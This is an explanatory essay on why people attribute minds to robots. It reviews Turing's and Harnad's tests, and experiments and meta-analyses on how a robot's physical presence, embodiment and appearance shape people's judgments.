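# Bodies, looks and behavior: what leads people to see minds in robots

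## Seeing a mind in a robot, and what the robotic Turing test assumes

People sometimes treat robots as if they had thoughts, intentions or feelings. They thank a robot vacuum cleaner, or say that a delivery robot "wants" to get past. Psychologists, philosophers and engineers who work on human-robot interaction study when and why this happens. Their experiments often test three possible causes: the robot's physical presence in the room, its humanlike appearance and its humanlike behavior.

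A simple example separates the effects of a robot's body, looks and behavior. A loudspeaker in a robot's head plays the sentence "I don't like it when the lights go out", and the head turns toward the listener. The listener may be standing beside the robot or watching it on a screen. The same words and movement may also come from an android, a robot with artificial skin, hair and a human face, built so that people will mistake it for a person. If people more readily believe that the robot dislikes the dark in one of these cases than in the others, something besides its behavior has influenced them.

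That possibility bears on the robotic Turing test proposed by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who calls it the Total Turing Test (also known as T3). A machine passes if it can do everything a person can do, in the physical world as well as in words. Harnad holds that such a machine deserves the same benefit of the doubt about its mind that people give one another. The test depends only on what the machine can do, not on how it looks.

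### What it is to credit a robot with a mind

Mind attribution means crediting something with mental states or capacities, such as beliefs, intentions or feelings. It is narrower than anthropomorphism, which means seeing humanlike qualities of any kind in something that is not human. Someone who sees a face in a robot's two cameras and speaker grille has anthropomorphized it, but may still think it has no mind. Galvez and Hanono (2024) reviewed questionnaires meant to measure whether people see minds in humanoid robots, which have a roughly human body plan but are plainly machines. Of 501 papers, 11 met their criteria. The questionnaires in those papers mostly treated mind attribution as one part of a general tendency to anthropomorphize, but Galvez and Hanono concluded that this tendency does not by itself imply mind attribution. They also found no agreed definition of mind attribution and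 no standard questionnaire, so participants in two experiments on "mind" may have answered quite different questions.

Social presence, the feeling of being with another social being, is also different from seeing a mind. A robot can give a lonely person a sense of company without the person having any opinion about its beliefs. Liking and trust are separate too, but experimenters often measure them in the same session, so a result about how pleasant people found a robot can easily be mistaken for a result about whether they saw a mind in it.

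### Agency and experience

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) used a web survey to test researchers' long-held assumption that people see minds on a single scale, from less mind to more. They presented 13 characters: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God, the respondent and Kismet, a robot built for social interaction. Eighteen surveys each covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans. Respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters, marking on a five-point scale which of the two was more capable of it. Six further surveys asked for personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. The analysis covered 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

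The three psychologists averaged each character's ratings on each of the 18 capacities, then calculated how strongly the capacities correlated across the characters. They applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated scores, and found two. One is experience, the capacity to feel, which covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and six other capacities. The other is agency, the capacity to plan, decide and act, which covers self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication, thought and recognizing other people's emotions. God, for example, scored high in agency and low in experience.

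Experience and agency are less distinct than their labels suggest. One factor accounted for 88 percent of the variation in the ratings and the other for 8 percent, and Gray and colleagues report that consciousness loaded almost equally on experience (0.71) and agency (0.69), where a loading works much like a correlation. The better reason to keep two dimensions is that they correlate with different moral judgments. Judgments of how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience. How painful respondents would find it to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. These figures are rough because there were only 13 characters, but the contrast is large.

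Theriault and Young (2014) write that people may see a robot as able to form complex goals but as less able to feel pain or fear, while they readily attribute sensations, but not plans, to a baby. A robot can therefore be rated higher on one dimension without being rated higher on the other, and a study that reports a single score for "mind" will not separate the two.

The survey has limits as evidence about robots. Respondents never met Kismet. They saw only a photograph and a short description in which the robot "perceives" social signals and answers with "his own signals", wording that already suggests it has a mind. Kismet was also the only robot among the characters. Finally, the scale was comparative, so a respondent who rated Kismet above the frog for planning may have thought that Kismet plans a great deal, that it plans very slightly, or only that frogs do not plan at all.

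In the same data, liking a character is only a rough proxy for attributing a mind to it. Liking and related judgments, such as wanting to save a character from destruction, correlated with both dimensions at between 0.38 and 0.72. *Feeling robots and human zombies*, a study of the unease that lifelike robots cause, starts from the idea that a human-looking robot is unsettling because it appears to have a human mind. If that is right, people may even like a lifelike robot less because they attribute more of a mind to it.

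### The intentional stance, and whether it involves belief

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining or predicting what something does by attributing beliefs and desires to it. A chess player who thinks "the program wants my queen" and moves the queen to safety is taking this stance, and the prediction is useful whether or not the program really wants anything. Dennett defined an intentional system as anything whose behavior can be explained and predicted this way, which leaves open whether it really has beliefs and desires.

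Many researchers who study robots conclude that people can attribute mental states to a machine without taking a position on whether the machine has them. Their usual example is a film that Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in the 1940s, in which small geometric shapes move around a screen. Viewers readily described what the shapes wanted, though they presumably did not think the shapes actually had desires.

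The separation is harder to maintain than it looks, because attributing a wish to a robot seems to mean believing that the robot has that wish. Attribution can't consist in saying "the robot thinks it is raining", since a person can attribute the thought without speaking. It can't consist in acting a certain way either, since someone who believes that a robot means harm may run away or stand still. But if attribution is a belief, nobody can attribute a wish to a robot and remain neutral about whether the wish is real.

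Anyone who wants to keep the neutral position needs another account of attribution. The most promising one relies on the difference between believing something and accepting it. A debater can accept a premise for the sake of argument without believing it, and a person watching a robot might likewise accept "it wants the ball" as a working assumption about where the arm will go next. People may also hold that the robot's wishes are real in the way a character's wishes are real within a novel, or that talk of wishes is shorthand for something in the circuits, or they may have no view.

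Researchers have only started to survey which of these positions ordinary people take. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) explored the question in a short study, *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, and plan to add finer-grained options and participants from several cultures. For now, a participant's remark that a robot "wanted" something is good evidence that they are taking the intentional stance, but weak evidence that they believe the robot has a mind.

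### Asking people, and watching what they do

An explicit measure is a direct question, such as the pain item in the survey of Gray and colleagues or a request to rate from one to seven whether a robot can feel fear. An implicit measure is an indirect sign of how people treat a robot, such as reaction time, gaze or brain activity. Thellman et al. (2017), in *The Intentional Stance toward Robots*, cite an experiment by Eva Wiese and colleagues in which people were more inclined to share attention with a robot, which roughly means looking where it looked, when they treated it as an intentional system. The experiment measured where people directed their attention, so the evidence did not depend on their opinions about machine minds.

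The two kinds of measure can disagree because they record people's responses at different moments. A direct question prompts reflection, and many adults will then answer that a machine feels nothing, even if they cried out when it nearly fell off a table. They may also give the answer they think a sensible person should give. Implicit measures avoid that problem, but a reaction time doesn't show what caused it. People may follow a robot's gaze because they think the robot is looking at something, or because anything that resembles a pair of eyes draws attention.

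Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, found a disagreement of this sort in a single experiment. Some participants saw a robot demonstrate second-order reasoning, or reasoning about what one mind thinks is going on in another, by correctly identifying where a ball was. The demonstration changed what participants said about the robot's mental abilities but not how they behaved in the interactive game. Perhaps their stated opinions had no influence on their behavior, or perhaps the game gave them no reason to act on those opinions. Either way, a finding about what people say about a robot may not hold for how they behave toward it.

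### Body, presence, looks and behavior

In *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, the broadest survey of the evidence, Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022) reviewed 155 empirical studies from psychology, neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. They found that people consistently attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans, though this pattern appears to depend on whether the machine engages people socially. The influences on attribution they list include the robot's behavior, appearance and identity, and the person's age and motivation. They also trace several conflicts in the literature to differences between what people report and what their behavior or brain activity indicates.

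The ordering cannot show why robots rank above computers, because a robot and a desktop computer differ in many ways at once. The robot has a body that moves, is often in the room, may have a face, and usually does different things. Isolating the effect of each of these four properties requires a separate comparison.

| Property | Meaning | Comparison that isolates it | What can spoil the comparison |
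|---|---|---|---|
| Physical embodiment | Having a material body, wherever the observer is | A real robot on video against an animated copy on the same screen | The copy may look or move less convincingly |
| Physical presence | Being in the same room as the observer | One robot in the room against the same robot on a screen | Apparent size, viewing angle and the chance of touch also change |
| Appearance | How the body looks | A machinelike and a humanlike body that run the same script | The two sets of motors may not produce the same movement |
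| Behavior | What the robot does and how it responds | One body that runs two different programs | Observers may come to suspect a hidden human operator |

Experimenters confound embodiment and presence more often than any other pair of properties. Comparing a robot in the room with an animated character on a monitor changes both at once, so a difference in the results could come from either. Published surveys of such experiments suggest that presence may matter, rather than embodiment. Behavior is in principle the easiest property to isolate, since a programmer can change it without changing the machine, as researchers did when they ran a nonverbal Turing test on the humanoid robot iCub. Appearance is harder to isolate because a humanlike face also raises expectations about what the robot will do, and the same clumsy movement can seem worse in an android than in a machine with visible joints.

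### Why Turing hid the body and Harnad brought it back

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game that hides the machine's body so that it cannot sway the judge. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the other players. The players may boast about their strength or charm, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration.

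Turing's principled reason for this arrangement was that it draws a "fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in "artificial flesh" to make it more human, even if chemists could one day imitate human skin perfectly. He did not want to penalize a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, any more than a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

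Turing also knew that looks influence people. He suggested that people who insist no machine could be kind or have a sense of humor are generalizing from the machines they have met, which were ugly and good for one narrow purpose. When he proposed building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it, he remarked that it could not go to school without the other children making excessive fun of it. He thought a machine could learn without legs or eyes, and he pointed to Helen Keller, the deafblind American writer, as proof that education needs only some form of two-way communication. He still thought it worth trying to give a machine the best sense organs that money could buy and then teach it English. Turing thought senses could help a machine learn to think, but he did not make them part of the test.

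Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, agreed with Turing that if a candidate can do everything people do, and people cannot tell its performance from a person's, its appearance is not a good enough reason to deny it a mind. He disagreed about which abilities to test, because the teletype that hid the machine's looks also hid most of what people can do, such as recognizing, handling and describing real objects and events. He argued that the candidate should be a robot whose interactions with physical things and other people match the full range of human abilities.

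Harnad had several reasons for wanting a model to reproduce the whole range of human abilities. A model that reproduces only a fragment of them is like a law of motion that holds for only some motions of some objects. Countless wrong models could fit the fragment, but far fewer could fit the whole range. Language also probably depends on the other abilities. Many species perceive and act without language, and Harnad knew of none that has language without perceiving and acting. He compared a machine that has only ever dealt in words to someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary alone, where each definition leads only to more words. He calls this the symbol grounding problem. For any words to have meaning, some must connect to things through the senses.

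His remaining reason comes from the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines a program that answers Chinese messages so well that no Chinese correspondent ever suspects a machine. He then supposes that he memorizes its rules and carries them out himself, matching shapes to shapes. He would be doing everything the program does without understanding Chinese, so he argues that running the program cannot be what produces understanding. Harnad accepted this argument against the typed test and tried applying it to a robot that can see. Such a robot must have sensors that turn light into some other signal. If Searle processes only the signals that come out of the sensors, he is not doing everything the robot does, so his failure to see proves nothing. If he also does the work of the sensors, he has to look at the objects, and then he does see. Harnad concluded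 that a test which includes seeing and handling things is immune to Searle's objection. Defenders of the typed test would dispute Searle's argument, replying that the understanding belongs to the whole system of rules and rule-follower. Harnad dismissed this reply as hand-waving.

Harnad accepted that no test, including the robotic Turing test, can guarantee that a body has a mind. Only the candidate could know whether it has one, and a perfect performer might have "nobody home". Turing had similarly observed that insisting on certainty leads each of us to doubt every mind but our own, and that people usually avoid this by keeping to the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

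### How people judge minds, and how they should

Harnad's argument combines a claim about what people do with a claim about what they would be justified in doing. In practice, he writes, everyone already uses some form of Turing test on everyone else, mostly without realizing it. He argues that if our only basis for judging that other people have minds is that they behave as we do, then we have no ground for refusing robots the same benefit of the doubt.

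Experimenters can test the descriptive claim. If the same words and movements lead people to see more of a mind in a robot in the room than on a screen, or with a human face than without one, then people go by more than behavior. Harnad guessed that a robotic exterior no longer ran much risk of biasing people about an otherwise convincing candidate, because the films of the Star Wars era had made them fond of "loveable tin heroes". Affection for a film character is weak evidence for that, but comparisons of presence and appearance can test whether bodies still sway judgments.

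A finding that bodies sway judgments would not refute the claim about justification, but it would remove one argument for it. Harnad could answer that people who go by a face or by closeness are making a mistake, and ratings could not show otherwise. But he could no longer appeal to what everyone instinctively does. He would need to argue that performance is the only evidence worth having, against people who think that what a thing is made of, or how its insides work, also bears on whether it feels. Harnad considered a stricter test that would match a person down to the neurons and molecules, and guessed that it would be unnecessary.

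High ratings also do not show that a robot has a mind. Turing called it absurd to settle whether machines think by anything like a Gallup poll, and the same objection applies to a questionnaire given after ten minutes with a robot. Harnad's test concerns a machine with the full range of human abilities, which a judge could examine for a lifetime, whereas the robots in experiments do a narrow task for a short time. Looks and presence may matter a lot when there is little behavior to judge, and less as people get to know the robot.

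## The same robot in the room and on a screen: three experiments

Harnad's appeal to everyday practice depends partly on whether physical presence sways people's judgments. Three experiments that bear on this compared a humanoid robot in the room with the same robot on a screen. People interacted with the robot in two of the experiments and only watched it in the third. The experimenters recorded how close the robot felt, how lifelike it seemed, and whether people liked it, confided in it or did what it asked. Few of these measures bear closely on whether people saw a mind in the robot.

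### A health interview with the robot Pearl

Sara Kiesler, Aaron Powers, Susan Fussell and Cristen Torrey of Carnegie Mellon University had people discuss their health with a robot or with an animated character modeled on it. The statistics are in a conference paper by Powers, Kiesler and colleagues (2007), *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot*. Wright (2021) summarizes the 2008 journal article, *Anthropomorphic interactions with a robot and robot-like agent*, under the same title. The conference paper and the journal article have the same authors, four conditions and instructions to participants, so they very probably describe a single experiment.

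The robot was Pearl, a "Nursebot" 53 inches tall with a synthetic male voice and an animated face. A programmer scripted the face's movements to match the dialogue. The researchers randomly assigned 113 people to four conditions. Pearl was in the same room as 37 of them. Another 38 saw Pearl by live video from a different room, close to its real size on a large screen. The remaining 38 talked to the animated character, or agent, half of them on a computer monitor and half on the large screen.

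The experimenter told every participant that they would "have a discussion with this robot about basic health habits". For 10 to 15 minutes the machine asked aloud about exercise, eating, weight and flossing, and participants typed their answers. It also asked awkward questions, such as whether they had ever deliberately said something hurtful. Participants then filled in a 120-question survey next to a bowl of snack bars, and the researchers counted how many bars they ate.

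Comparing Pearl with the agent tests physical embodiment, and comparing Pearl in the room with Pearl on live video tests physical presence. The table gives the main averages, and its last column covers only presence. By convention, a difference is significant if one at least as large would occur less than 5 percent of the time when the conditions had no real effect (p < 0.05).

| Measure | Agent on monitor | Agent on large screen | Pearl on live video | Pearl in the room | Room against live video |
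|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelikeness, 1 to 7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 | Not significant |
| Sense of presence | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 | p < 0.05 |
| Helpful, useful and enjoyable | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.4 | p < 0.05 |
| Minutes of conversation | 12.6 | 13.0 | 13.8 | 13.7 | No difference |
| Words about one's own bad behavior | 28.6 | 22.6 | 16.3 | 15.7 | Not significant |

Lifelikeness is the measure closest to the question of minds. Participants rated how humanlike, lifelike, natural and machinelike the machine was, with the last item reversed. They found Pearl more lifelike than the agent (F = 10, p < 0.001, where F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them). The half-point difference between Pearl in the room and Pearl on video was not statistically significant. Powers and colleagues did find that Pearl in the room differed from the other three conditions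 combined (F = 9.8, p < 0.001), but that test groups the robot on video with the agents, so it can't isolate the effect of physical presence. Even the highest average, 3.9, was just below the middle of the scale.

Pearl in the room also received the highest average rating on each of six personality traits. Its responsiveness averaged 4.91, compared with 4.37 on live video and about 4.1 for the agents. Its competence averaged 5.34, compared with 5.05 and 4.7. Being in the room made almost no difference to dominance (4.59 against 4.57). The six ratings combined were significantly higher in the room than on video (F = 5.1, p < 0.05). Competence and responsiveness are the traits closest to agency, but people also call spreadsheets competent and touchscreens responsive without thinking that they plan anything.

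People's behavior followed a different pattern. They talked for about a minute longer with Pearl than with the agent (F = 5.5, p < 0.05) and wrote less to Pearl about their own bad behavior (F = 4.8, p < 0.05). Neither difference depended on whether Pearl was in the room or on video. Participants in the different conditions did not differ reliably in whether they admitted to bad behavior at all.

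The two accounts seem to conflict over eating. Later researchers cite the 2008 article for the finding that people who took health advice from the robot in the room were more likely to choose a healthy snack, but Powers and colleagues had found no differences in the calories that participants ate. Both could be true, since someone can pick a healthier bar and eat more of it, but the effect is too uncertain to rely on. People's stated plans to exercise, floss or eat salads in the coming week did not differ reliably across the four conditions either (p = 0.12), though Pearl may have had more influence in the room than on video (p = 0.08).

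Physical presence made recall worse. Pearl or the agent had mentioned several ways to keep the mind active, such as crosswords, chess and reading. When asked later to list them, people who had talked to the agent recalled 2.5 on average, people who had seen Pearl on video recalled 2, and people who had been in the room with it recalled 1.4. The gap between room and video was one of the clearest in the experiment (F = 10.3, p < 0.01). Powers and colleagues suggest that the robot in the room may have distracted people, who were visibly more entertained by it.

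None of the measures they describe tests whether participants thought Pearl could want, believe or feel anything. Disclosure might still count as an implicit measure. Powers and colleagues attribute the shorter confessions to "evaluation apprehension", the worry about being judged that people feel in front of others, and worrying about a robot's judgment seems to require treating it as something that judges. But people may also write less because a real machine with a camera-like face reminds them that researchers will read their answers. Wright's explanation is that participants regarded the agent more as an administrative procedure that needed their details. If so, the agent made them less guarded, and Pearl had no particular effect.

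Wright also reports that participants did not regard the agent as a "real" robot, and that some were disappointed to meet a software character. The instructions may have contributed to this, because the experimenter had promised every participant a conversation with "this robot" and 38 of them met a drawn character instead. Their disappointment could explain some of the agent's low ratings, which would make the effect of embodiment look larger than it is. The comparison between Pearl in the room and Pearl on video avoids this problem, because both groups met the robot they had been promised.

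An earlier pair of studies fits the results for time and disclosure. Kidd and Breazeal, in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions*, compared a robot with an animated character and found that people engaged with the two differently and perceived them differently. After a second study, they attributed the difference to the robot being a physical thing, which the table in the introduction calls embodiment, rather than to its presence. They concluded that people would react similarly to a robot that was somewhere else.

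### Moving books for a robot

In *The effect of presence on human-robot interaction*, Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2008) at Yale University had participants work with a humanoid robot to move books. The robot was either in the room or on a video display. Separate tasks examined whether people greeted the robot, cooperated with it and trusted it, and how much personal space they gave it.

In 2011 the team published a longer journal article that included another video condition. Flat video hides depth, so viewers may not be sure which spot a robot is gesturing toward. People who don't follow the robot's request may then have misunderstood it, in which case their failure wouldn't be evidence of how they regard the robot. To rule this out, the researchers gave some participants a second live view, filmed from above, on an additional screen.

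People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it both in person and on video. These behaviors are a weak test of presence, because when nearly everyone does them in every condition, there is little room for a difference to show. The result is still relevant to how people see minds in robots, because it shows how little a friendly response requires, since people greeted even a robot on a monitor.

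Participants were more likely to fulfill an unusual request when the robot was in the room than when it appeared on video, and they gave it more personal space. Both differences remained when the video group could also see the robot from above, so misread gestures do not explain them. In their questionnaire answers, participants also reported a more positive interaction overall with the physically present robot.

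The researchers treated compliance with the odd request as a sign of trust. One way to trust the robot is to suppose that it has a reason for its request, which would mean attributing a mind to it, since having a reason means having some goal or belief. But compliance would look the same if a person acted out of politeness, found it more awkward to refuse something three feet away, or assumed that the experimenters had planned the request and wanted it carried out. A robot standing in the laboratory may make it more obvious that the request is part of the experiment.

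A simpler explanation for personal space is that a robot with moving arms can hit someone who comes too close, while a robot on a monitor can't. People don't need to see a mind in the robot to avoid it, just as they walk wide around a swinging gate. Keeping a distance could also be a courtesy, as it is between strangers. Comparing a robot with its image doesn't separate these two explanations, but an experimenter could try to do so by measuring how much room people give an equally large machine with no social role.

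The results for greeting, cooperation, compliance and distance therefore show how people treat a robot, but they don't establish what people think is going on inside it. The questionnaire result is about how good people found the interaction, which is closer to liking than to seeing a mind.

The results of Bainbridge and colleagues seem to conflict with those of the Carnegie Mellon team on whether presence changes behavior. In the health interview, people behaved much the same toward Pearl on live video as toward Pearl in the room, but in the book tasks they behaved differently toward the robot in the room than toward the one on a screen. The difference may come from the tasks. Nothing in the interview depended on where Pearl was, since participants typed their answers and could respond to Pearl's questions just as easily from another room. When people are moving books, a robot in the same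 room can point at things, get in the way and see, or seem to see, whether they do as it asks. Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, found that robots were generally more persuasive and better regarded in the room than on a screen, but the effect of presence probably also varies with what the robot and the person are doing.

### Watching Roboy in a museum

In both of these experiments, the robot's behavior could vary with what the participant did. In *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality*, Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021) kept it as constant as they could by having people watch a scripted scene. Their robot, Roboy, is 1.2 meters tall, with the proportions of a child and visible artificial muscles and tendons. Its cartoon face is projected onto a shell from behind.

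The researchers recruited 120 people, mostly visitors to a museum of media art and technology in Austria, and analyzed the answers of 119, aged 17 to 75. None had met the robot, Roboy, before. Every participant saw the same scene, which lasted 4 minutes and 25 seconds. An actor called Max, introduced as a member of the museum's technical staff, sat beside Roboy and talked through what it could do for him as a personal assistant. Roboy reminded him of an appointment, looked up a motor part online and helped him find a birthday present for his mother. At one point it told Max it had not understood him.

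The scene was a Wizard of Oz performance, in which a hidden technician operated Roboy so that it followed the script. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to watch in one of four ways:

- live, in the same room as the actor and the robot;
- in virtual reality (VR), through a headset that showed a stereoscopic film of the scene across 160 degrees of the horizontal field of view;
- as a 3D film on a 55-inch monitor, through shutter glasses;
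- as an ordinary 2D film on a 55-inch monitor.

All three films came from one recorded performance. The researchers put two cameras where a live participant would have sat, spaced to imitate a pair of eyes, and used only one camera's footage for the 2D film. The VR group saw footage of the real robot, whereas many VR studies use a computer-generated model. This method is about as close as an experimenter can get to showing the same words and movements in the room and on a screen.

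Afterward participants rated the robot and the experience on scales from 1 to 7. Four items measured immediacy, or how direct the scene felt, such as whether Roboy seemed within the participant's grasp and whether they felt they were in the middle of the scene. Five pairs of opposites, such as synthetic against real and mechanical against organic, measured human likeness. Other items covered eeriness, likability and whether people would want to buy such a robot.

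The way people watched the robot made some difference in a test of all five outcomes together (p = 0.004), but only two of the outcomes contributed to that difference.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Live | VR | 3D film | 2D film | Test across the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediacy | 4.88 | 4.48 | 3.86 | 3.43 | F = 7.10, p < 0.001 |
| Human likeness | 3.53 | 2.91 | 3.30 | 3.11 | F = 2.75, p = 0.046 |

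Immediacy rose steadily from the 2D film to the live scene. The live group scored significantly higher than the 3D group (p = 0.002) and the 2D group (p < 0.001), but not higher than the VR group (p = 0.168). The 3D and 2D groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.271). Viewing format accounted for about 16 percent of the variation left after controlling for age and gender. That is a solid effect but an unsurprising one, since the items measured whether the robot seemed to be right there, and the live group was in the room with it.

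Ratings of human likeness followed a different order from ratings of immediacy. People who watched live rated Roboy significantly more humanlike than people in VR did (p = 0.006), but not significantly more than people who saw the 3D film (p = 0.279) or the 2D film (p = 0.088). The VR group gave the lowest average rating, although VR came second for immediacy, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of either film group. If a feeling of closeness made Roboy seem more human, the VR ratings should have been near the live ones. Mara and colleagues call the finding surprising. The headset's image quality may partly explain it, but they could not check because they did not vary picture quality within each way of watching.

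The overall result for human likeness could be due to chance, because it only just reached significance and was one of five outcomes. If the researchers had divided the usual threshold by five to correct for this, the result would not have been significant, while the result for immediacy easily would have been. The experiment could also have missed modest effects, because Mara and colleagues chose 30 people per group to detect medium to large differences. The gap in human likeness between the live scene and the 2D film was 0.42 points, a little under half a standard deviation, and groups of this size would miss a real gap that large more often than not.

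The four groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of eeriness (p = 0.131), likability (p = 0.572) or intention to buy (p = 0.574). Mara and colleagues suggest that researchers continue to assume, for now, that the way people see a robot makes no substantial difference to how they respond to it, and they warn against generalizing from a single experiment.

The correlations in their data help explain why watching live could strongly raise immediacy without changing liking. Across all participants, people who felt more immediacy also liked Roboy more, but the correlation was only 0.27. Watching live instead of on a 2D screen raised immediacy by about one standard deviation. Even if the whole correlation came from immediacy causing liking, that increase would raise likability by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, far too little to detect reliably in groups of 30.

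Mara and colleagues did not measure mind attribution. They mention that other researchers explain the difference between live and televised robots by a sense of social presence, which includes regarding the machine as capable of acting and experiencing. These capacities nearly match the two dimensions of mind that Gray and colleagues found. However, the four immediacy items cover only nearness and involvement. The human likeness items concern what the robot seems to be made of and how natural it looks, so someone could rate Roboy as thoroughly mechanical and still believe that it remembers Max's appointments and cares about his mother's birthday. One likability item, whether the participant would harm Roboy given the chance, involves a judgment linked to perceived experience, but the researchers averaged it with items about whether Roboy is a great invention.

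Three members of the team had presented an earlier version in 2017. Neuroscience News' *Live Interactions With Robots Increase Their Perceived Human Likeness*, a press release from the International Communication Association, describes a comparison of Roboy live, in VR and on a 2D screen. People who watched live rated the robot most humanlike, though they and the VR group agreed about how real it seemed. The robot, the errands and the running time of the scene are identical to those in the 2021 article, so the 2017 results may come from some of the same participants and should not count as an independent replication. The title of the 2017 presentation states that a robot seems more humanlike in real life than on video. In the 2021 analysis, the live group rated the robot more humanlike than the video group did, but the difference was not significant.

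### What else changes when a robot moves onto a screen

Several other things usually change when a robot is in the room instead of on a screen, and some of them could affect the ratings even if people see no more or less of a mind in it.

**Apparent size.** A robot on a laptop is much smaller than one in the room, and large things attract attention. In the experiment by Powers and colleagues, however, the on-screen agent looked larger than the robot, Pearl. Pearl's head was 8 inches wide and took up about 10 degrees of the participant's field of view in the room and about 9 degrees on the projection screen. The agent's head took up about 12 degrees on the monitor, because participants sat close to it, and about 15 degrees on the large screen, where it was wider than Pearl's real head. Participants still found the agent less lifelike than Pearl. The two versions of the agent did not differ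 reliably in ratings, conversation time or disclosure, which also suggests that size mattered little, although with 19 people in each group only a large effect would have been detectable. In the Roboy experiment the researchers matched the viewing position, but Roboy may still have appeared at different sizes on the monitor and in the headset, which covers 160 degrees.

**Viewing angle and depth.** A camera fixes the viewpoint, whereas someone in the room can lean to see around the robot's arm and judge how far away it is. Mara and colleagues placed their cameras where a live participant would have sat, and the 3D film and headset restored some depth, but people in VR could only turn their heads within a scene filmed from one spot. Bainbridge and colleagues' overhead picture supplied the missing information about gestures but not the experience of seeing a body in space. The remaining gap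 between their video and live groups could come from presence or from that experience. It is hard to say whether the two are different, because being able to look at something from any side may be part of what it means for it to be present.

**Novelty.** A Eurobarometer survey cited by Mara and colleagues found that 85 percent of people in the European Union had never used a robot at home or at work. Most people have seen plenty of robots in films, so a robot in the room is more novel than one on a screen. Novelty could make people enjoy the encounter more and pay more attention to the robot but less to what it says, which would explain both the good ratings and the poor recall in the health interview. If so, the advantage of presence should shrink as people get used to the robot. The experiments with Pearl and Roboy couldn't show this because participants met the robot only once, for at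 most a quarter of an hour. Powers and colleagues wrote that researchers needed to know more about the long-term effects of interaction.

**Watching or taking part.** Roboy never spoke to the people who rated it. Mara and colleagues chose this design to keep the content and timing the same for everyone, though they accepted that most meetings between people and robots are different. If presence matters mainly when a robot addresses someone, asks them for something or stands in their way, an experiment in which people only watch would miss its effect. This could explain why the live scene hardly changed the ratings of Roboy, while people obeyed the robot with the books more in person. In *Virtual reality check*, Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme had people interact with a mobile service robot in a museum scenario, either in the real world, in VR or in a game-like version on a screen. They too measured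 trust and engagement, not mind attribution.

People who take part can also learn more about the robot than bystanders can. A bystander who hears Roboy tell Max about his appointments can't discover that a technician is following a script, because the bystander can't ask Roboy anything outside it. A participant can ask a follow-up question, change the subject or interrupt. Wright reports that participants in the health interview noticed that the robot was not flexible enough for a natural conversation. People who notice such a limit may credit the robot with less of a mind, whether or not it is in the room with them.

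## Surveys and meta-analyses of physical presence

An experiment with 30 or 40 people in each group can easily miss a modest effect of physical presence, or find one by chance. Researchers have therefore surveyed many experiments to see which way the results pointed, or conducted meta-analyses, which convert the results to a common scale and average them, usually giving larger experiments more weight. Surveys from 2015 and 2019 found that results favored physically present robots. More recent meta-analyses mostly found no reliable average difference, although they don't rule out sizable effects in particular situations.

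### Why Li credited presence and not embodiment

In *The benefit of being physically present*, Jamy Li reviewed 33 experimental works that compared how people interacted with physical robots and with virtual agents. For each effect, he judged which version did better, but he did not average the effect sizes. The works involved a robot in the same room as the participant, a video feed of the same robot, and an on-screen animated character that stood in for it.

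People found a robot in the room more persuasive than the same robot on video, saw it more positively and performed better with it. They did not respond differently to a real robot on video and an animated character. Li therefore concluded that physical presence, and not physical embodiment, accounts for how people respond to social robots. This contradicts Kidd and Breazeal's explanation of their own results.

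Recording only which condition did better treats small and large differences alike, so repeated results in favor of physical presence do not show how much it matters. The finding that filmed and animated robots fare alike also calls for caution, because small experiments can easily miss a real difference.

The design also lacks one condition, physical presence without a body, because an ordinary animated character can't be in the room without one. Li's evidence therefore supports the claim that a body makes little difference on a screen, but it doesn't show that presence would have an effect without a body.

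### What Deng, Mutlu and Matarić added

Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019), in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, reviewed 65 studies published between 2003 and 2017 to examine the embodiment hypothesis, which holds that a physical body measurably changes how people perceive a social interaction and how well they perform in it. They focused on robots that do their job by socializing, such as tutors and companions, and so have no practical need for a body. Since a virtual agent is simpler and cheaper, they asked when a physical robot is worth using.

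They use "embodiment" more broadly than Li does. Their definition draws partly on structural coupling, the idea that a system is embodied in an environment if each can disturb the other. A robot on a table meets that condition, since it can knock over a participant's cup and the participant can push it. A robot on video still has a body, but it can't touch the cup. This definition counts much of what Li calls presence as embodiment, so some of the apparent disagreement over which of the two matters is about words.

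*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, summarizes the review as finding that a physical body improves people's perceptions of an agent compared with virtual versions, and that it can improve task performance, particularly when the robot is in a superior or subordinate role. It also cites an experiment by Leyzberg and colleagues in which a personalized robot tutor in the room produced greater learning gains than personalized tutoring from a voice or a virtual character. Learning gains don't measure whether pupils see a mind in the tutor, since a pupil may simply concentrate harder when a machine on the desk is facing them.

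### From counting to averaging

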